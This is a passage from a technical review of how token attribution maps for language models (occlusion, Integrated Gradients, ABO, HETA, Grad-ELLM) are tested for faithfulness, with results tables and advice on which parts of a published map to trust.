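Trinh and colleagues tested this effect by training models on some of the passages that later appeared in their prompts. Training changed which passages ranked highest. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56. The scores also couldn't be used to tell whether a passage contained information from the training data. The best method classified 52 percent of passages correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

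The choice between rescoring and regeneration also affects which map looks best. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained summaries using either the log-probability of the original text or the similarity between the original and regenerated text. The rankings differed, and a map generally did best on the measure used to produce it. Maps based on log-probabilities also did well on the other measures, but 88 machine-learning practitioners judged maps based on one of the similarity measures to be more faithful. Their judgments don't test whether the maps reflect how the model works.

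### Prompts unlike the training data

Deleting words can leave ungrammatical text such as "Translate to : The is". As with occlusion, part of the change in the prediction may come from the broken grammar rather than the loss of the deleted words' information.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual such prompts are for two versions of Gemma-2B. They counted a changed movie review as unusual if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original reviews. The table shows the share of changed reviews that were unusual when the words to change were selected using occlusion.

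| Change to the chosen words | Model fine-tuned on the task | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Replaced with an "unknown" token | 1.8% | 97.3% |
| Hidden from attention | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's alternative test has another model, the editor, rewrite the highest-scoring words so that the text stays fluent but the predicted label changes. The fewer words the editor has to rewrite, the better the attribution. With the fine-tuned model and one of the editors, scores based on gradient size required masking 33.5 percent of a review on average, compared with 44.6 percent for random scores. Integrated Gradients required 45.7 percent, but they used only five points on its path, fewer than the 20 to 300 that its inventors recommend.

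Even a fluent replacement can change the verdict. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the top 20 percent of words and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other texts. They then compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive rating with probability 0.78, and an empty text one with probability 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so these two words preserve

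(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79%

of the signal. That beats 92 percent of the random selections. With replacement instead of deletion, the same two words preserve 39 percent and beat only 68 percent of them.

Across seven models and four English datasets, the results of deletion and replacement differed most for attention scores in Llama-3.2 on a reasoning task. Those scores beat 86.4 percent of random selections under deletion but only 42.6 percent under replacement. For long movie reviews, replacement usually gave the higher percentage.

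The comparison with random selections is needed because removing almost any words damages a prediction. Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method beat random selections less than half the time, and 14 of those 18 used gradient scores. Some fell short of 50 percent by less than a point, so they may be no worse than random. In a separate test on reasoning steps, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an apparently excellent raw deletion score of 0.95 on commonsense questions but beat random selections only 19 percent of the time.

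### When completeness and deletion disagree

Completeness offers a check that requires no deletion: the scores of Integrated Gradients should add up to the change in f between the baseline and the input. Nguyen measures the part they miss as

gap = |Σᵢ scoreᵢ − Δf| / |Δf|

where Δf is that change. For an answer with several tokens, the numerators and denominators are added up separately before dividing.

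In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B, much of the gap comes from abrupt switches between sub-networks. Nguyen either recomputed the routing (the selection of sub-networks) at every point on the path or froze it as it was for the real input. The table shows the median gap for 60 questions.

| Points on the path | Routing recomputed | Routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
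| 200 | 47% | 17% |

With recomputed routing, more points didn't reliably reduce the gap. Freezing the routing reduced it for all 60 questions at 50 points and for 57 at 200 points. The same code satisfied completeness almost exactly on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely to have caused the gap.

Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts from a masked text and fills in the words over several rounds. The fill-in order stayed fixed during attribution. In its base version, the gap fell from 97 percent with one point to 18 percent with 256. This fits the explanation that abrupt choices along the path cause the problem, but the two models differ in many other ways.

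Despite the large gaps, the rankings for OLMoE beat random orders for 91 percent of output tokens in the deletion test and 78 percent in the insertion test. Each test changed 12 positions and used five random orders for comparison. Some of this success could come from attention sinks, since blanking out a high-scoring BOS token can disrupt the whole network.

The completeness gap correlated only weakly with a ranking's advantage over random (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). This makes sense because completeness depends on the sum of the scores, while the other tests depend on their order. If f changes by 20 and three tokens score 6, 3 and 1, the scores miss half the change but may still be in the right order. Giving each token 20/3 would satisfy completeness without showing which token matters most.

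### Finding a password in a long prompt

Another way to test attributions is to build a prompt in which the relevant text is known. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long unrelated text and asked for the password. When the model answered correctly, they scored the prompt tokens for "Yin" and computed

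hit ratio = score of the system prompt, secret sentence and question / total score

They tested seven existing methods on Llama-2-7B, and most of them on two other models. The table shows the hit ratios, in percent, for some of the methods. "Even scores" gives every token the same score.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
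|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even scores | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

At 10,000 tokens, every existing method gave more than 90 percent of the total score to irrelevant text. Much of that score went to punctuation and common words such as "the".

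The hit ratio can fall with length even when relevant tokens stand out more on average. About 72 tokens were relevant in the Mistral prompts. With AT2, the average relevant token scored 3.3 times as much as the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens, and 8.2 times as much at 10,000. The hit ratio still fell because small scores on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. The percentage of the total score assigned to a whole region of a long prompt can therefore be very misleading, even when the highest-scoring tokens are informative.

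The hit ratio counts every word of the system prompt and the question as relevant, so a method can score well without finding the password. It also assumes that the unrelated text has no effect on the answer, although extra tokens compete for attention.

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is called Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). It adds a number αⱼ to the raw attention score of every prompt token j, in all layers and heads, before softmax. It then searches for the values that minimise

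−log p(target) + λ Σⱼ σ(αⱼ)

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and λ controls how strongly the search penalises large biases. The first part favours biases that make the target more probable. The second keeps most of them small, and the remaining large ones mark the important tokens.

The idea came from a prompt with three contradictory passwords. The model originally answered with the first, "Yin", but increasing attention to the second sentence raised the probability of that sentence's password, "Vin", from about 14 to 40 percent and changed the answer.

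ABO also helped shorten prompts. When Zhang and colleagues removed the 95 percent of tokens that ABO scored lowest, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 36.2 percent when AT2 chose the tokens. When they removed only half, the two methods gave almost the same accuracy.

However, a large bias shows that more attention to a token would help produce the target, not that the model relied on that token. In one maths problem, the model overlooked the word "remaining" and gave a wrong answer, which was corrected by increasing attention to that word. ABO could therefore give "remaining" a high score for the correct answer even though the model had overlooked it. The method also needs a new search for each example, and its results can vary from run to run.

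### HETA: attention paths, curvature and masking

Two methods from 2026 score all earlier tokens separately for each prediction. The first is HETA, by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. Its score for token i is

scoreᵢ = Mᵢ · (½ Sᵢ + ½ Iᵢ)

- Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention paths that end at the current prediction, weighted by the size of its value vectors.
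- Sᵢ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes when the token's embedding changes. It comes from the second derivatives of the log-probability, which form the Hessian matrix.
- Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the token.

Curvature can detect an influence that the gradient misses. At x = 0, the function x² has a slope of 0 but a second derivative of 2. But if a function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its slope and curvature are both zero on the flat part, so only the masking term Iᵢ can detect the influence there.

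Because HETA multiplies by Mᵢ, a token with little direct attention can score low even if masking it has a large effect. For example, a token with M = 0.5, S = 0.2 and I = 1.0 scores 0.30, while one with M = 0.05, S = 0.2 and I = 3.0 scores 0.08.

To test HETA, Pramanik and colleagues put part of a story before a science passage and asked a question about the science, so the attribution should fall on the science passage. They took the share of attribution on the science tokens that GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking had marked as relevant, and subtracted the share on the story. HETA scored 4.25 to 5.10, and the next best method, ReAGent, scored 3.35 to 3.78. A difference between two shares can't exceed 1, so these values must be on some other scale, which makes their size hard to interpret. The test also covers attributions for only the first token of each answer, so it doesn't show how HETA handles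 the model's own earlier output.

HETA also takes a lot of computation. Its default version approximates the curvature in windows of 512 tokens, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model it uses only the last six layers. Pramanik and colleagues say that long texts are a weakness of the method.

### Grad-ELLM and keeping equal numbers of words

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduce a faster method called Grad-ELLM. For each output token, it starts with the gradient w of that token's logit with respect to the output of an attention layer. The score of an earlier token i is then

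Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ · Σ_c w_c v_ic)

where v_ic is entry c of the token's value vector and λᵢ measures how well its key matches the current query. Grad-ELLM rescales these matches to lie between 0 and 1 and doesn't apply softmax, which would concentrate the weight on a few tokens. For example, if w = (2, −1), v = (1, 0.5) and λ = 0.4, the score is 0.4 · (2 − 0.5) = 0.6. Grad-ELLM adds up the scores from several layers. For a movie review, this took 0.32 seconds, compared with 6.45 for Integrated Gradients.

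Huang and Chan also found a flaw in the "soft" tests that Pramanik and colleagues used for HETA. These tests keep or remove each token at random, with a probability that depends on its score. This avoids a fixed cutoff, but a method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more tokens. The table shows results from the original sufficiency test for Llama-3.1-8B on movie reviews. A higher result means that the kept tokens preserve the prediction better.

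| Method | Words kept on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random attribution scores beat every established method in this test, apparently because they kept far more words. HETA scored up to several times as high as its rivals in such tests, but part of that lead may also come from keeping more words.

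To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their mean equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. Scores of 0.81 and 0.09 have a mean of 0.45. With α = ½ they become 0.9 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.6 and keep the same order. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve. π-Soft-NS measures how well keeping the high-scoring tokens preserves the prediction, and π-Soft-NC measures how much removing them changes it.

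On π-Soft-NS, DeepLIFT, a method related to gradient times input, had the best average in one of the two main models, while gradient times input and plain gradients tied for first in the other. On π-Soft-NC, Grad-ELLM had the highest average in both models, leading DeepLIFT by 0.919 to 0.887 in one and by only 0.520 to 0.517 in the other.

Even the larger lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without it, Grad-ELLM would average 0.550, behind raw attention at 0.567. On the two tasks where the models wrote longer texts, some other method did better than Grad-ELLM on both measures in both models. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers separately for each model and dataset, using the same measures they report, which favours their method.

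The tests so far let the model redirect its attention after words were removed. Huang and Chan repeated them with the original attention weights held fixed, so that mainly the content of the missing words mattered. Grad-ELLM then no longer ranked first in one of the models. A token can therefore matter through its content or through its effect on where the model attends, and a single ranking may not capture both.

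Equalising the number of words also exposed a problem with all the methods. In the example curves for short movie reviews, they generally beat random scores only when more than half of the words were kept or removed. The methods may rank the top words in the wrong order, or those words may not be enough without the words around them.

### What to trust in a published map

The most credible part of an attribution map is usually a small group of high-scoring tokens, provided that removing them changes the prediction more than removing the same number of random tokens. The claim that these tokens matter is stronger if the result holds for more than one way of removing text, and it must be about the same prediction and the same eligible tokens as the test.

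Exact percentages are less reliable. They depend on the method and the baseline, and in a long prompt, small errors on thousands of tokens can dominate the total. The ranking of tokens with similar scores is also uncertain.

A low attribution score does not prove that a passage is irrelevant, because the model may also have the same information from elsewhere in the prompt, from the output it has already written, or from training. Removing all copies from the text can test the first two possibilities. Replacing the fact with an invented one and checking whether the new answer follows the change can help test the third.

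A map can also look sensible without being accurate. Basu and Chakraborty measured how closely the highest-scoring words matched those that people had marked as important, and found almost no correlation between this agreement and the results of their removal test.

Good average results don't guarantee that a particular map is right either. Nguyen's rankings failed to beat random orders in 9 percent of deletion tests. When a decision depends on one map, a developer can run the deletion test on that example. Testing the map's ranking and five random orders, with 12 deletions each, takes about 72 runs of the model.
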